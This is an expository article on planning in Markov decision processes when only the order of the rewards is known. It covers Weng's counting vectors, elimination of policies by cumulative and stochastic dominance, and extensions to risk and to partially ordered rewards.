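# Eliminating policies by dominance when only the order of the rewards is known

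## What is known when only the order of the rewards is known?

Elimination by dominance is a technique from decision theory and automated planning. It applies when a planner knows the probability of every outcome and can rank the outcomes, but cannot say how much better one is than the next. The planner often cannot identify the best plan from such a ranking, but can still rule plans out. If one plan does at least as well as another under any numbers that fit the ranking, the planner can eliminate the other.

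The problems here are sequential, meaning that each action earns a reward now and also affects which situations come later. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each action taken in a state, and the probabilities that the action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

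A policy followed from some starting state produces a random stream of rewards, one per step. If the stream never ends, its plain sum may be infinite, so the usual practice is to multiply a reward received $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is then the expected discounted sum

$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

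with $R(s_t,a_t)$ the reward at step $t$. When the rewards are numbers, some policy that fixes a single action for each state has the highest value from every starting state at once, and standard algorithms find it.

### Why the numbers may be missing

All of this needs numerical rewards, which can be hard to obtain. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, points out that a planner can usually estimate transition probabilities by experiment and statistics, but has no comparable procedure for deciding that a reward should be 7 and not 9. The literature on eliciting preferences suggests that people find such judgments hard. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) adds that a system's dynamics tend to be stable across an application while rewards differ from user to user, and that a reward function, unlike a state transition, can almost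 never be observed directly.

Weng's other reason is that some rewards are qualitative to begin with. His example is a robot crossing hostile ground, where zones have been classified from past observations as safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. Slippery ground and imprecise motors make the robot's motion uncertain, and probabilities describe that uncertainty well, but the risk levels are only ordered labels.

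These two reasons are slightly harder to reconcile than the paper suggests. If rewards are merely hard to elicit, true numbers exist but the planner doesn't know them, so it makes sense to ask which policies do well under every candidate set of numbers. If the rewards are labels, we first need an argument that they correspond to numbers at all. Weng gives one, discussed below.

An ordinal reward MDP is an MDP in which the order of the rewards is known but their numerical values are not. The rewards are levels $r_1 > r_2 > \dots > r_n$, with $r_1$ the best.

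### A choice that flips

Weng gives a two-state example showing that the rewards cannot be replaced by arbitrary numbers in the same order. In state 1, the planner can take action $a$, which gives a small reward and leaves the process in state 1, or action $b$, which gives a big reward but moves the process to state 2 with probability 0.5. State 2 offers only action $a$, which gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, $b$ therefore gives a larger immediate reward than $a$ but risks a next step with no reward.

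Suppose the big reward is 2, the small one 1 and the absence of reward 0. Always taking $a$ in state 1 gives $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. For $b$, the values in the two states satisfy

$$V(1) = 2 + 0.5\,[\,0.5\,V(1) + 0.5\,V(2)\,], \qquad V(2) = 0 + 0.5\,V(1).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V(1) = 2 + 0.375\,V(1)$, so $V(1) = 2/0.625 = 3.2$. Action $b$ has the higher value, 3.2 against 2.

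If the rewards are instead 10, 9 and 0, which is the same order, action $b$ is worth $10/0.625 = 16$ and action $a$ is worth $9/0.5 = 18$, so $a$ is better. A planner who used either set of numbers as a placeholder might not notice that the numbers had determined which action was better.

### Counting the rewards

For each policy and starting state, let $N_i$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy receives reward $r_i$. Receiving $r_i$ at step $t$ adds $\gamma^t$ to the count, so earlier rewards add more than later ones. The list $N = (N_1, \dots, N_n)$ is the policy's counting vector. It depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the placement of the levels, all of which the planner knows.

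Computing it takes no new machinery. Weng replaces each reward $r_i$ by the $i$-th unit vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and solves the ordinary value equations one component at a time:

$$N^\pi(s) = e_{i(s)} + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, N^\pi(s'),$$

where $i(s)$ is the level of the reward that $\pi$ earns in state $s$. This amounts to $n$ systems of linear equations that share the same coefficients, so the work of solving one carries over largely to the rest.

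In the two-state example $r_1$ is the big reward, $r_2$ the small one and $r_3$ no reward. Under $b$ the equations read

$$N(1) = e_1 + 0.25\,N(1) + 0.25\,N(2), \qquad N(2) = e_3 + 0.5\,N(1).$$

Substitution gives $0.625\,N(1) = e_1 + 0.25\,e_3$, so $N(1) = (1.6,\ 0,\ 0.4)$. Under $a$ the reward is $r_2$ at every step, so $N(1) = (0, 2, 0)$. The same equations give the vectors from state 2.

| Action taken in state 1 | Starting state | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
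|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| $a$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the levels have numerical values $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the value of a policy is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by the value of its level, $V = N_1u_1 + \dots + N_nu_n$. With the values 10, 9 and 0, $b$ has the value $1.6 \times 10 = 16$, as before. Only the $u$'s are now unknown, and the value of every policy is linear in them.

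Each count $N_i$ is the sum of the policy's occupancy measure over all state-action pairs that earn $r_i$. The occupancy measure gives the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state.

### Why two of the values are free

Every row of the table adds up to 2. Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), proves that this holds in general. The process earns exactly one reward at each step, of whatever level, and the step at time $t$ contributes $\gamma^t$ to the total. Hence

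$$N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_n = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

for every policy and every starting state. With a finite horizon of $h$ steps the common total is $(1-\gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)$.

Because the total is constant, the planner can shift and rescale the rewards without changing the ranking of policies. Replacing every $u_i$ by $\lambda u_i + c$, with $\lambda > 0$, changes the value of each policy from $V$ to $\lambda V + c/(1-\gamma)$, and the added term is the same for all policies. If the best and worst levels differ, the planner can therefore choose $\lambda$ and $c$ so that $u_1 = 1$ and $u_n = 0$. An admissible reward function is an assignment of numbers on this scale that respects everything known about the levels. So far, only the order is known, so with three levels an admissible reward function is just a number $u_2$ between 0 and 1.

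On this scale, action $b$ has value 1.6 in state 1 and action $a$ has value $2u_2$, so $a$ is better when $u_2$ is above 0.8 and $b$ is better when it is below. The values 2, 1, 0 rescale to $u_2 = 0.5$, which favors $b$, and 10, 9, 0 rescale to $u_2 = 0.9$, which favors $a$. From state 2 the comparison is 0.8 against $u_2$. The threshold must be the same because the first step from state 2 is identical under both policies.

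The value 0.8 is easier to interpret when the counts are divided by their total. Action $b$ then yields the best reward with a discounted share of 0.8 and the worst with a share of 0.2, while $a$ always yields the middle reward. The planner must decide whether the middle reward for certain is worth more than an 80 per cent chance of the best reward and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, and the ranking doesn't determine the answer. The ranking also gives no probabilities over the values of $u_2$, so we can't conclude that $b$ is four times as likely as $a$ to be right because it is better over four fifths of the interval.

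The threshold also depends on the discount factor. Solving the equations for general $\gamma$ gives a threshold of $2/(2+\gamma)$, which is close to 1 when $\gamma$ is near 0 and falls towards 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A planner who cares more about later steps gives more weight to the idle steps that $b$ causes, and so prefers $a$ at a lower middle reward.

With two levels, no values are unknown, since $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$. Weng notes that such problems need no elicitation of rewards, because the best policy is the one that collects $r_1$ most often. Each further level adds one unknown number, so the robot's problem, with four risk levels, has two unknowns.

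Weng mentions an exception in passing. If the process can reach a final state where no action is taken and no reward arrives, the total counts differ between policies and the argument fails. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and there are two reward levels. One policy earns $r_1$ once and stops, which gives counts of $(1, 0)$. Another earns $r_2$ forever, which gives counts of $(0, 2)$. If $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$, the first policy has the higher total reward, 1 against 0. If we add 2 to both values, the second has the higher total, 4 against 3. A modeller can make the total count constant again by letting the process continue in the final state and treating "nothing further happens" as a separate reward level, but must then specify where that level belongs in the order.

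### What the counts leave out

Everything so far relies on Weng's explicit assumption that two histories with the same discounted counts are equally good, whatever the sequence in which the rewards came. Discounting makes this assumption stronger than it sounds. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the first step has weight 1 and all later steps together have weight 1. A history that starts with $r_1$ and then brings $r_2$ forever therefore has the same counts, $(1, 1)$, as one that starts with $r_2$ and then brings $r_1$ forever, so the model treats them as equally good. Using expected counts for policies adds the assumption that policies with the same expected counts are equally good, even if their risks differ. For example, a single coin toss that decides between the best reward forever and the worst reward forever has the same counting vector as a fresh toss at every step, although the single toss is a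 far bigger gamble.

Ordinary MDPs make both commitments too, so anyone who accepts the standard model already accepts them. But when rewards are qualitative, the existence of the numbers $u_i$ still needs to be justified. Weng does this with a representation theorem. Suppose that preferences over counting vectors are complete and transitive, that adding the same rewards to both sides never changes a preference, and that any advantage, repeated often enough, can outweigh any other. Then there are numbers $u_1, \dots, u_n$ such that one vector is at least as good as another exactly when its weighted sum $\sum_i N_iu_i$ is at least as large.

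In the robot example, the last of these conditions is the most likely to fail. It fails if the operator would accept any amount of mild danger to avoid the slightest extra exposure to the very dangerous zones, and no finite numbers can represent that preference. Weng finds such preferences questionable because they allow no compensation between levels. This objection seems right for many problems, though perhaps not for all those that involve risk.

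His theorem also starts from the counts. Later work starts from preferences over uncertain outcomes and examines when a sum of rewards can express them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's usual axioms of expected utility are too weak to guarantee this, so counting rewards restricts a planner's preferences more than those axioms do. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that even for preferences with the Markov property, a planner may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards, and that plain addition suffices only under an extra additivity axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an exact characterisation with five axioms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates these as the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms together with "Temporal $\gamma$-indifference", a condition on how preferences respond to delay.

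### Earlier ordinal models

Work on planning without numerical rewards long predates Weng's model. In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, Mitten (1974) replaced the real-valued objective in the standard recursive method for multi-stage problems with preference relations, and gave conditions under which the recursion still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten intended the method to be interactive, with a computer presenting alternatives at each stage and the decision-maker picking the best. Sobel extended ordinal dynamic programming to infinite horizons in 1975, and a later note, *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, generalises several of his results.

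Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, group Weng's model with these two, but they also point out that Mitten's version assumes a lot, namely preferences between "intermediate policies" in each state. An ordinal reward MDP requires only a single ranking of $n$ levels, and it needs the counting assumption because that ranking provides so little information.

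Possibilistic MDPs make the uncertainty ordinal as well as the rewards. *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making* (Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang, 1998) develops a version in which each possible result of an action has a degree of possibility, from impossible to completely possible, and each final state has a degree of satisfaction. Its cautious criterion is based on the worst result but gives less weight to results of low possibility. It uses minima and maxima where an ordinary MDP uses sums and products. However, the planner must put possibility and satisfaction on a common scale to compare them, which is a strong assumption because they are quite different things.

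Scoring policies by minima and maxima also loses information. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, call this the drowning effect and illustrate it with a startup owner, rich but unknown, who can save or advertise. Saving has a slight possibility of leading to poverty and advertising has none, yet over two steps both policies score 0.5. Weng objects that possibility degrees may not suit a system whose behaviour is really random. His model keeps the probabilities, so a planner can still compare policies by how often each is expected to earn each reward.

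## When is one policy at least as good as another for every reward that respects the order?

In the two-state example, whether action $a$ or $b$ is better depends on the value of the middle reward, so a planner who knows only the order can eliminate neither. For some other pairs of policies, one is at least as good as the other for every reward that respects the order. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that every policy's counts add up to 10, and policies X and Y have counting vectors $(3, 4, 3)$ and $(2, 4, 4)$. X collects the best reward once more than Y and the worst reward once less, so its value is higher by $u_1 - u_3$. This difference cannot be negative when the rewards respect the order, so the planner can eliminate Y without knowing $u_2$.

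Comparing the vectors component by component does not show this. Pareto dominance, the usual rule for vectors, ranks one vector above another if it is at least as large in every component and larger in at least one. It leaves X and Y unranked because X is larger in the first component but smaller in the third. The rule treats a higher count of the worst reward as an advantage. Weng rejects it for ordinal rewards because it cannot even rank one unit of a better reward above one unit of a worse one. If two vectors have the same sum and one is at least as large in every component, they must be identical, so Pareto dominance on raw counts would never eliminate a policy when the totals are equal.

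### Counting from the best level down

To fix this, Weng applies Pareto dominance to cumulative counts instead of raw ones. A policy's cumulative vector is $C = (C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $C_i = N_1 + \dots + N_i$ is the expected count of rewards at least as good as $r_i$.

| Policy | Counting vector | Cumulative vector |
|---|---|---|
| X | (3, 4, 3) | (3, 7, 10) |
| Y | (2, 4, 4) | (2, 6, 10) |
| Z | (1, 8, 1) | (1, 9, 10) |

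X now beats Y in the first two components and equals it in the third. X and Z remain incomparable because X has more of the best reward (3 against 1) while Z has more rewards that are at least middling (9 against 7). On the scale with $u_1 = 1$ and $u_3 = 0$, X has value $3 + 4u_2$ and Z has value $1 + 8u_2$, so Z is better when $u_2$ exceeds 0.5 and X is better below that.

The last component is the same total for every policy, so the test needs only $n-1$ comparisons. In the two-state example, the cumulative vectors from state 1 are $(1.6, 1.6, 2)$ for $b$ and $(0, 2, 2)$ for $a$. Neither vector dominates the other, which agrees with the flip at $u_2 = 0.8$.

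### Why the test is exact

A policy's value depends on the cumulative counts in a simple way, so $n-1$ comparisons are enough to answer the question for infinitely many reward functions.

Think of the levels as a staircase. The worst level is worth $u_n$, and the step up from $r_{i+1}$ to $r_i$ adds $u_i - u_{i+1}$. A reward includes that step exactly when it is at least as good as $r_i$, which happens $C_i$ times in expectation. Adding up the steps gives

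$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i u_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} C_i\,(u_i - u_{i+1}) + C_n u_n.$$

Substituting $N_i = C_i - C_{i-1}$, with $C_0 = 0$, and collecting the terms in each $C_i$ gives the same identity. For X it gives $3(u_1 - u_2) + 7(u_2 - u_3) + 10u_3$, which expands to $3u_1 + 4u_2 + 3u_3$.

Now compare two policies with cumulative vectors $C$ and $C'$ and equal totals. The terms in $u_n$ cancel, leaving

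$$V - V' = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (C_i - C'_i)(u_i - u_{i+1}).$$

Every step $u_i - u_{i+1}$ is at least 0 because the rewards respect the order. If $C_i \ge C'_i$ for every $i$, no term of the sum is negative, so the policy with cumulative counts $C_i$ is at least as good as the other for all such rewards.

The converse follows from threshold rewards. For each $i$ below $n$, the threshold reward at $i$ gives the value 1 to $r_i$ and every better level, and 0 to every worse level. A policy's value under this reward is $C_i$. So if $C_i < C'_i$ for some $i$, the second policy is better under the threshold reward at $i$, and the first cannot dominate it.

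The test for weak dominance is the same whether or not admissible reward functions can give equal values to levels that the planner ranks strictly. A threshold reward does give some of these levels equal values, but an arbitrarily small change to the numbers can turn the ties into strict differences. If the second policy is better under the threshold reward, it stays better after a small enough change, so it is also better under some reward function without ties.

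Comparing two policies under the threshold rewards is enough because every admissible reward function is a weighted average of them. The weights are the steps $u_i - u_{i+1}$, which add up to $u_1 - u_n = 1$. For instance, $(1,\ 0.9,\ 0)$ is 0.1 times $(1, 0, 0)$ plus 0.9 times $(1, 1, 0)$. A policy that does at least as well as another under each threshold reward therefore does at least as well under every admissible reward function.

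*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* relies on this equivalence. It describes a planner that asks a user to compare bundles of rewards. The planner applies the cumulative test first because it takes little computation, and solves a linear program only if that test fails. Before the user has answered any questions, the two tests give the same result.

### First-order stochastic dominance

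A policy's discounted shares of the rewards, $N_i/C_n$, form a probability distribution over the reward levels. With an infinite horizon, this is the distribution of a reward drawn at random from the policy's stream by picking step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The ratio $C_i/C_n$ is the probability that the drawn reward is at least as good as $r_i$.

Weng points out that, in these terms, the cumulative test is first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another in this sense if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of that outcome or a better one. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that any two distributions over two outcomes are comparable, but that with three or more outcomes some pairs are not. Likewise, with two reward levels only $C_1$ has to be compared, so dominance ranks every pair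 of policies. With three levels, it can't rank some pairs, such as X and Z.

Economists developed stochastic dominance in the 1960s to compare risky prospects without knowing a person's exact utility function. Atkinson and Bourguignon extended it in 1982 to distributions over several dimensions of economic status, and Levy surveyed the field in 1992. *Stochastic dominance in an ordinal world* (1996) observes that the existing rules applied to income, wealth and rates of return, which all have a cardinal scale, and develops rules for ordinal data that are consistent with expected utility theory. The first-order rule is the easiest to carry over because it doesn't use the distance between outcomes. Second-order dominance, which economists use for people who dislike risk, depends on those distances because it compares areas under the distribution curves.

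At a minimum, a method of choosing a policy should never prefer a dominated one. Weng uses this standard to reject the most frequent reward as a criterion. Suppose one policy yields the three reward levels, from best to worst, in proportions 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and another yields them in proportions 0.31, 0.3 and 0.39. The most frequent reward is the middle one under the first policy and the worst one under the second, so the first ranks higher by this criterion. But the cumulative proportions are $(0, 0.6, 1)$ for the first policy and $(0.31, 0.61, 1)$ for the second, so the second is better under every strictly ordered reward.

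A planner can also impose dominance as a constraint. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, constrain the distribution of the rewards that a policy earns, using a dominance relation suited to risk-averse preferences. They show that this requirement can be written as a set of linear constraints on the occupancy measure. The first-order version is linear because each $C_i$ is a sum of entries of the occupancy measure.

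### What a planner may safely remove

So far "dominates" has mostly meant weak dominance, $C_i \ge C'_i$ for every $i$. Strict dominance also requires $C_i > C'_i$ for at least one $i$, since the threshold reward at that level then gives the first policy a higher value. Under any reward whose values are strictly ordered, every step $u_i - u_{i+1}$ is positive, so the strictly dominating policy is better. The two policies can tie only if some levels have equal values. For instance, $(3, 4, 3)$ strictly dominates $(2, 5, 3)$, but the two tie if $u_1 = u_2$.

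The distinction matters because two different policies can have the same counting vector. For example, a robot might have two mirror-image routes around an obstacle. Each weakly dominates the other, so a planner who deletes every policy weakly dominated by another will delete both. If these are the two best routes, none of the remaining policies achieves the best value.

Strict dominance avoids this, because two policies cannot strictly dominate each other. It is also transitive, so if the planner removes Y because of X, and X because of W, then W strictly dominates Y. On a finite list this chain must end at a policy that nothing removes, so every eliminated policy has a survivor that is at least as good under every admissible reward function. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that fix one action per state, so this guarantee holds for any list of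 them. An infinite list may have no survivors. For example, if there are two levels and the $k$-th policy has $C_1 = 5 - 1/k$, each policy is strictly dominated by the next.

Strict dominance keeps every duplicate. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, encounter the same problem with a different kind of dominance, discussed below, and define a smaller set that needs only one best policy for each utility function. The alternative is to use weak dominance with a tie-breaking rule, which removes policies one at a time and never uses a removed policy to eliminate another. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* filters vectors in roughly this way, storing them as a set so that identical vectors appear only once, and then deleting dominated vectors one by one.

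### Policies with different total counts

If the process can stop, two policies may have different total counts, and the terms in $u_n$ no longer cancel. Adding a constant to all the rewards can then reverse the comparison, as in the earlier example of a policy that stops. So when only the order is known, no policy dominates another with a different total count.

To make progress the planner must know what a reward is worth compared with no reward at all. Weng supplies this by assuming that one of the levels, $r_k$, is neutral, meaning that receiving it is neither good nor bad. Fixing $u_k = 0$ and repeating the staircase argument in both directions from $r_k$ gives

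$$V = \sum_{i<k} C_i\,(u_i - u_{i+1}) \;-\; \sum_{i>k} (N_i + \dots + N_n)(u_{i-1} - u_i).$$

A policy now weakly dominates another when, for every level better than neutral, it collects at least as many rewards at that level or better and, for every level worse than neutral, it collects no more rewards at that level or worse. Neutral rewards don't affect the comparison, so the ordinary test gives the same result if a stopped process is allowed to continue with neutral rewards.

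Whether one policy dominates another can depend on which level is neutral. Suppose that the robot from Weng's example can reach its goal by a short route with three safe steps and two mildly dangerous ones, or by a long route with nine safe steps and one mildly dangerous one, and that steps count equally without discounting. If a safe step is neutral, only the dangerous steps count, and the long route dominates because it has one and the short route has two. But the operator may think that even a safe step is worse than having arrived. The neutral level is then "arrived", which lies above "safe", and the comparison must also count all steps that are safe or worse. The long route has ten of these and the short route has five, so neither route dominates.

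### One starting state or all of them

A counting vector depends on both the policy and the starting state, so the comparison between two policies can change with the starting state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, note that this happens even with ordinary numerical rewards. It does little harm in that case, because some policy is best from every state. With ordinal rewards there is usually no such policy, so the planner has to decide which comparison matters.

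Let policy $\pi$ have the counts $(3, 4, 3)$ from state 1 and $(1, 8, 1)$ from state 2, and let $\rho$ have $(2, 4, 4)$ and $(3, 4, 3)$. Then $\pi$ strictly dominates $\rho$ from state 1, but the two are incomparable from state 2. A planner can therefore use $\pi$ to eliminate $\rho$ if the process is known to start in state 1, but not if the policy is meant for any starting state.

The starting state is often random with known probabilities. The value of a policy is then the average of its values over the starting states, so the planner can average the counting vectors in the same way and compare the results. If the process starts in state 1 with probability $p$, the cumulative counts are $(1 + 2p,\ 9 - 2p,\ 10)$ for $\pi$ and $(3 - p,\ 7 - p,\ 10)$ for $\rho$. The second component is always larger for $\pi$, and the first is at least as large for $\pi$ when $p \ge 2/3$. So $\pi$ dominates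 $\rho$ for those values of $p$, even though it doesn't dominate from state 2.

If one policy weakly dominates another in every state, it also does so from any particular start, so requiring dominance in every state justifies fewer eliminations. With strict dominance, this can reverse when two policies differ only in states that the process never reaches from its start. The policies tie from the start, so strict dominance there keeps both, while a comparison in every state might remove one. A planner with a fixed start should therefore break ties as described above, and will then never keep more policies than the every-state comparison would.

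### When expected counts are not enough

Expected counts ignore risk, and this affects which policies a planner eliminates. In the earlier gamble, a single coin toss decides whether the policy earns the best reward at every step or the worst. Over ten steps without discounting, its expected counts are $(5, 0, 5)$. Another policy always earns the best reward in four steps and the worst in six, so its counts are $(4, 0, 6)$ and the gamble strictly dominates it. But someone who needs the best reward at least three times is certain to succeed with the steady policy and has only a 50% chance with the gamble.

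The elimination is correct for anyone who values a policy by its expected sum of rewards. This person doesn't, because their utility is not a linear function of the sum. Research on planning with several objectives, where each reward is a vector of numbers, distinguishes two ways to evaluate a policy. "Scalarised expected returns" means taking the expected total of each objective and then applying the utility function. "Expected scalarised returns" means applying the utility function to each possible outcome and then taking the expectation.

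Hayes and colleagues use two lotteries to show that it can matter whether a utility function is applied before or after taking the expectation. The first lottery gives $(4, 3)$ or $(2, 3)$ with equal probability. The second gives $(1, 3)$ with probability 0.9 and $(10, 2)$ with probability 0.1. If the utility of $(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, applying it to the expected outcomes gives 18 for the first lottery and 12.02 for the second. Taking the expected utility instead gives 19 and 19.4, which reverses the preference. The two calculations always agree when the utility function is linear, so the distinction is unnecessary in an ordinary MDP.

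They recommend expected utility for decisions that a person makes only once, such as the choice of a medical treatment. That seems reasonable, but the difference between expected utility and expected counts comes from the shape of the utility function. Someone with a linear utility can use expected counts even for a one-time decision.

For anyone else, dominance has to compare whole distributions of returns. When the return is a single number, first-order stochastic dominance does this for every increasing utility function $u$. If $F_X$ and $F_Y$ are the cumulative distribution functions of two returns, then integration by parts gives

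$$E[u(X)] - E[u(Y)] = \int u'(z)\,[F_Y(z) - F_X(z)]\,dz,$$

which is at least 0 whenever $F_X(z) \le F_Y(z)$ for every $z$. This is the staircase argument again, with $u'(z)$ in place of the steps between levels. The difference lies in what the distribution describes. Here it is the total return of a whole run, and earlier it was one reward drawn from the stream.

Vector returns are harder to compare. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) say that one policy distributionally dominates another if, for every vector $v$, it is no more likely than the other to give a return that is at most $v$ in every component. It must also strictly dominate in at least one component taken alone. They prove for two objectives that such a policy has higher expected utility if the utility function is increasing and its cross-derivative is never positive, which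 means that an increase in one objective is never worth more when the other is higher.

The motivating example is a patient who wants a treatment that balances efficacy and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two. One plan is equally likely to give $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and another always gives $(0.45, 0.45)$. The first plan has the better expected outcome, $(0.5, 0.5)$, but its expected utility is 0, while the second plan's is 0.2025. The second plan is therefore better for this patient, and distributional dominance does not eliminate it.

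However, the product has a positive cross-derivative, so the theorem doesn't cover this patient, and in other cases the criterion ranks the worse plan for them higher. A plan that is equally likely to give $(1.1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ distributionally dominates one that is equally likely to give $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$, yet the expected products are 0 and 0.5. Adding a small separate bonus for each objective would make the utility strictly increasing without changing which plan the patient prefers. Hayes and colleagues state a similar theorem for all increasing utility functions, but their proof relies on an earlier result that includes the restriction on the cross-derivative.

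The restriction suits ordinal rewards better than it suits the patient's case. With three levels and $u_3 = 0$, the return of a single run is $C_1(u_1 - u_2) + C_2 u_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are now the random cumulative counts of that run. A risk-averse person's utility is an increasing, concave function of this return, so its cross-derivative in $C_1$ and $C_2$ is never positive. If one policy's joint distribution of $(C_1, C_2)$ distributionally dominates another's, the dominated policy can therefore be eliminated for every ordered reward and every such utility function. The coin-tossing policy does not dominate the steady one in this sense, because half of its runs end with both counts at 0.

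Distributional dominance is the stricter test, so it eliminates fewer policies. Röpke and colleagues prove that it always implies dominance of the expected returns, so it never eliminates a policy that comparing expected returns would keep. It also requires the planner to compute the distribution of returns, which the linear equations for the expected counts do not provide.

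## What changes when some rewards cannot be ranked against each other?

The cumulative test adds up counts from the best level down, so it needs a complete ranking of the levels. Sometimes the planner has only a partial one. Suppose the robot on hostile ground can be in a safe zone, a zone where it may suffer damage, a zone where an enemy may detect it, or a zone with both risks. The safe zone is best and the zone with both risks is worst, but the operator may be unable to say whether damage or detection is worse.

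Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, give two reasons why some outcomes may be unranked. An agent may have to act before it has the information to complete the ranking, or two outcomes may have no common basis for comparison. Asking more questions could resolve only the first case. The difference doesn't matter much for elimination, because in both cases the planner can discard a policy if another does at least as well under all reward values that respect the comparisons the operator does make.

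### The upper-set test

A partial order on the levels ranks some pairs and may leave others unranked. It must be transitive, so if $p$ ranks above $q$ and $q$ above $r$, then $p$ ranks above $r$. An upper set is a set of levels that contains everything ranked above any of its members. The robot's levels are $b$ (best), $x$, $y$ and $w$ (worst), with $x$ and $y$ unranked against each other. The upper sets are the empty set, $\{b\}$, $\{b,x\}$, $\{b,y\}$, $\{b,x,y\}$ and the set of all four levels. The set $\{x\}$ is not an upper set because it leaves out $b$.

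Let $N(U)$ denote the expected count of rewards in the set $U$. When total counts are equal, $N$ weakly dominates $N'$ exactly when $N(U) \ge N'(U)$ for every upper set $U$. With a complete ranking, the nonempty upper sets are $\{r_1\}$, $\{r_1, r_2\}$ and so on, so this condition reduces to the cumulative test.

The staircase argument still works. Take any numbers that respect the partial order, let $v_1 > \dots > v_m$ be the distinct values among them, and let $U_j$ be the set of levels worth at least $v_j$. Each $U_j$ is an upper set, because a level ranked above one of its members is worth at least as much. A policy's value is

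$$V = \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} N(U_j)\,(v_j - v_{j+1}) + N(U_m)\,v_m.$$

As before, the last term is the same for both policies and the steps are positive, so a policy that passes the test has at least as high a value as the other. Conversely, if $N(U) < N'(U)$ for some upper set $U$, the threshold reward that gives 1 to the levels in $U$ and 0 to the rest respects the order and makes the second policy better.

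The test is also equivalent to requiring dominance under every complete ranking that keeps the known comparisons and fills in the missing ones. Any reward values consistent with the partial order are also consistent with at least one such ranking, which the planner can find by sorting the reward levels by value and breaking ties in line with the partial order. Conversely, any values consistent with one of these complete rankings are consistent with the partial order. The two requirements therefore cover the same reward functions.

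Three policies with a total count of 10 illustrate this.

| Policy | $(b, x, y, w)$ | $\{b\}$ | $\{b,x\}$ | $\{b,y\}$ | $\{b,x,y\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (2, 4, 2, 2) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| G | (2, 3, 3, 2) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| H | (1, 3, 2, 4) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

F and G are incomparable, since F has more in $\{b,x\}$ and G has more in $\{b,y\}$. Their values differ by $u_x - u_y$, and the operator has not settled the sign of that difference. If $x$ ranks above $y$, then $\{b,y\}$ is no longer an upper set and F dominates G, while if $y$ ranks above $x$, G dominates F. Both dominate H, so the planner can eliminate H even if the operator has not decided whether damage is worse than detection.

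### How much ranking does elimination need?

If no two levels are ranked, every set of levels is an upper set, including each level on its own. One policy then dominates another only if its count of every level is at least as high. When the totals are equal, the two count vectors must then be identical, so strict dominance eliminates nothing.

Dominance may eliminate few policies even when many of the rewards are ranked. Suppose the reward levels fall into two groups, with a complete ranking inside each group and no comparison between them. Each group is an upper set, so a dominating policy needs at least as high a total in each group as the policy it dominates. Because the overall totals are equal, both group totals must then match exactly, and few pairs of policies will satisfy this. Adding one level that ranks below both groups removes the difficulty, because a policy can then gain in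 both groups by collecting fewer of the worst rewards.

The number of upper sets can also be a problem. If $k$ mutually unranked levels lie between a best level $b$ and a worst level, any choice of middle levels together with $b$ is an upper set, so there are $2^k$ comparisons. For $k = 20$ that is 1,048,576. Checking every complete ranking would take far more, since there are $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, rankings.

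### Moving counts upward

A planner can run the same test without listing the upper sets. In *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977) rank one probability distribution at least as high as another if it gives every bounded increasing function at least as high an expectation. From a result of Strassen, they derive the equivalent condition that there is a pair of random outcomes, one with each distribution, in which the outcome from the higher distribution is always at least as high as the other. Such a pairing is called a coupling. The equivalence is usually called Strassen's theorem, although *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) points out that Strassen mentioned it only briefly, as a possible application.

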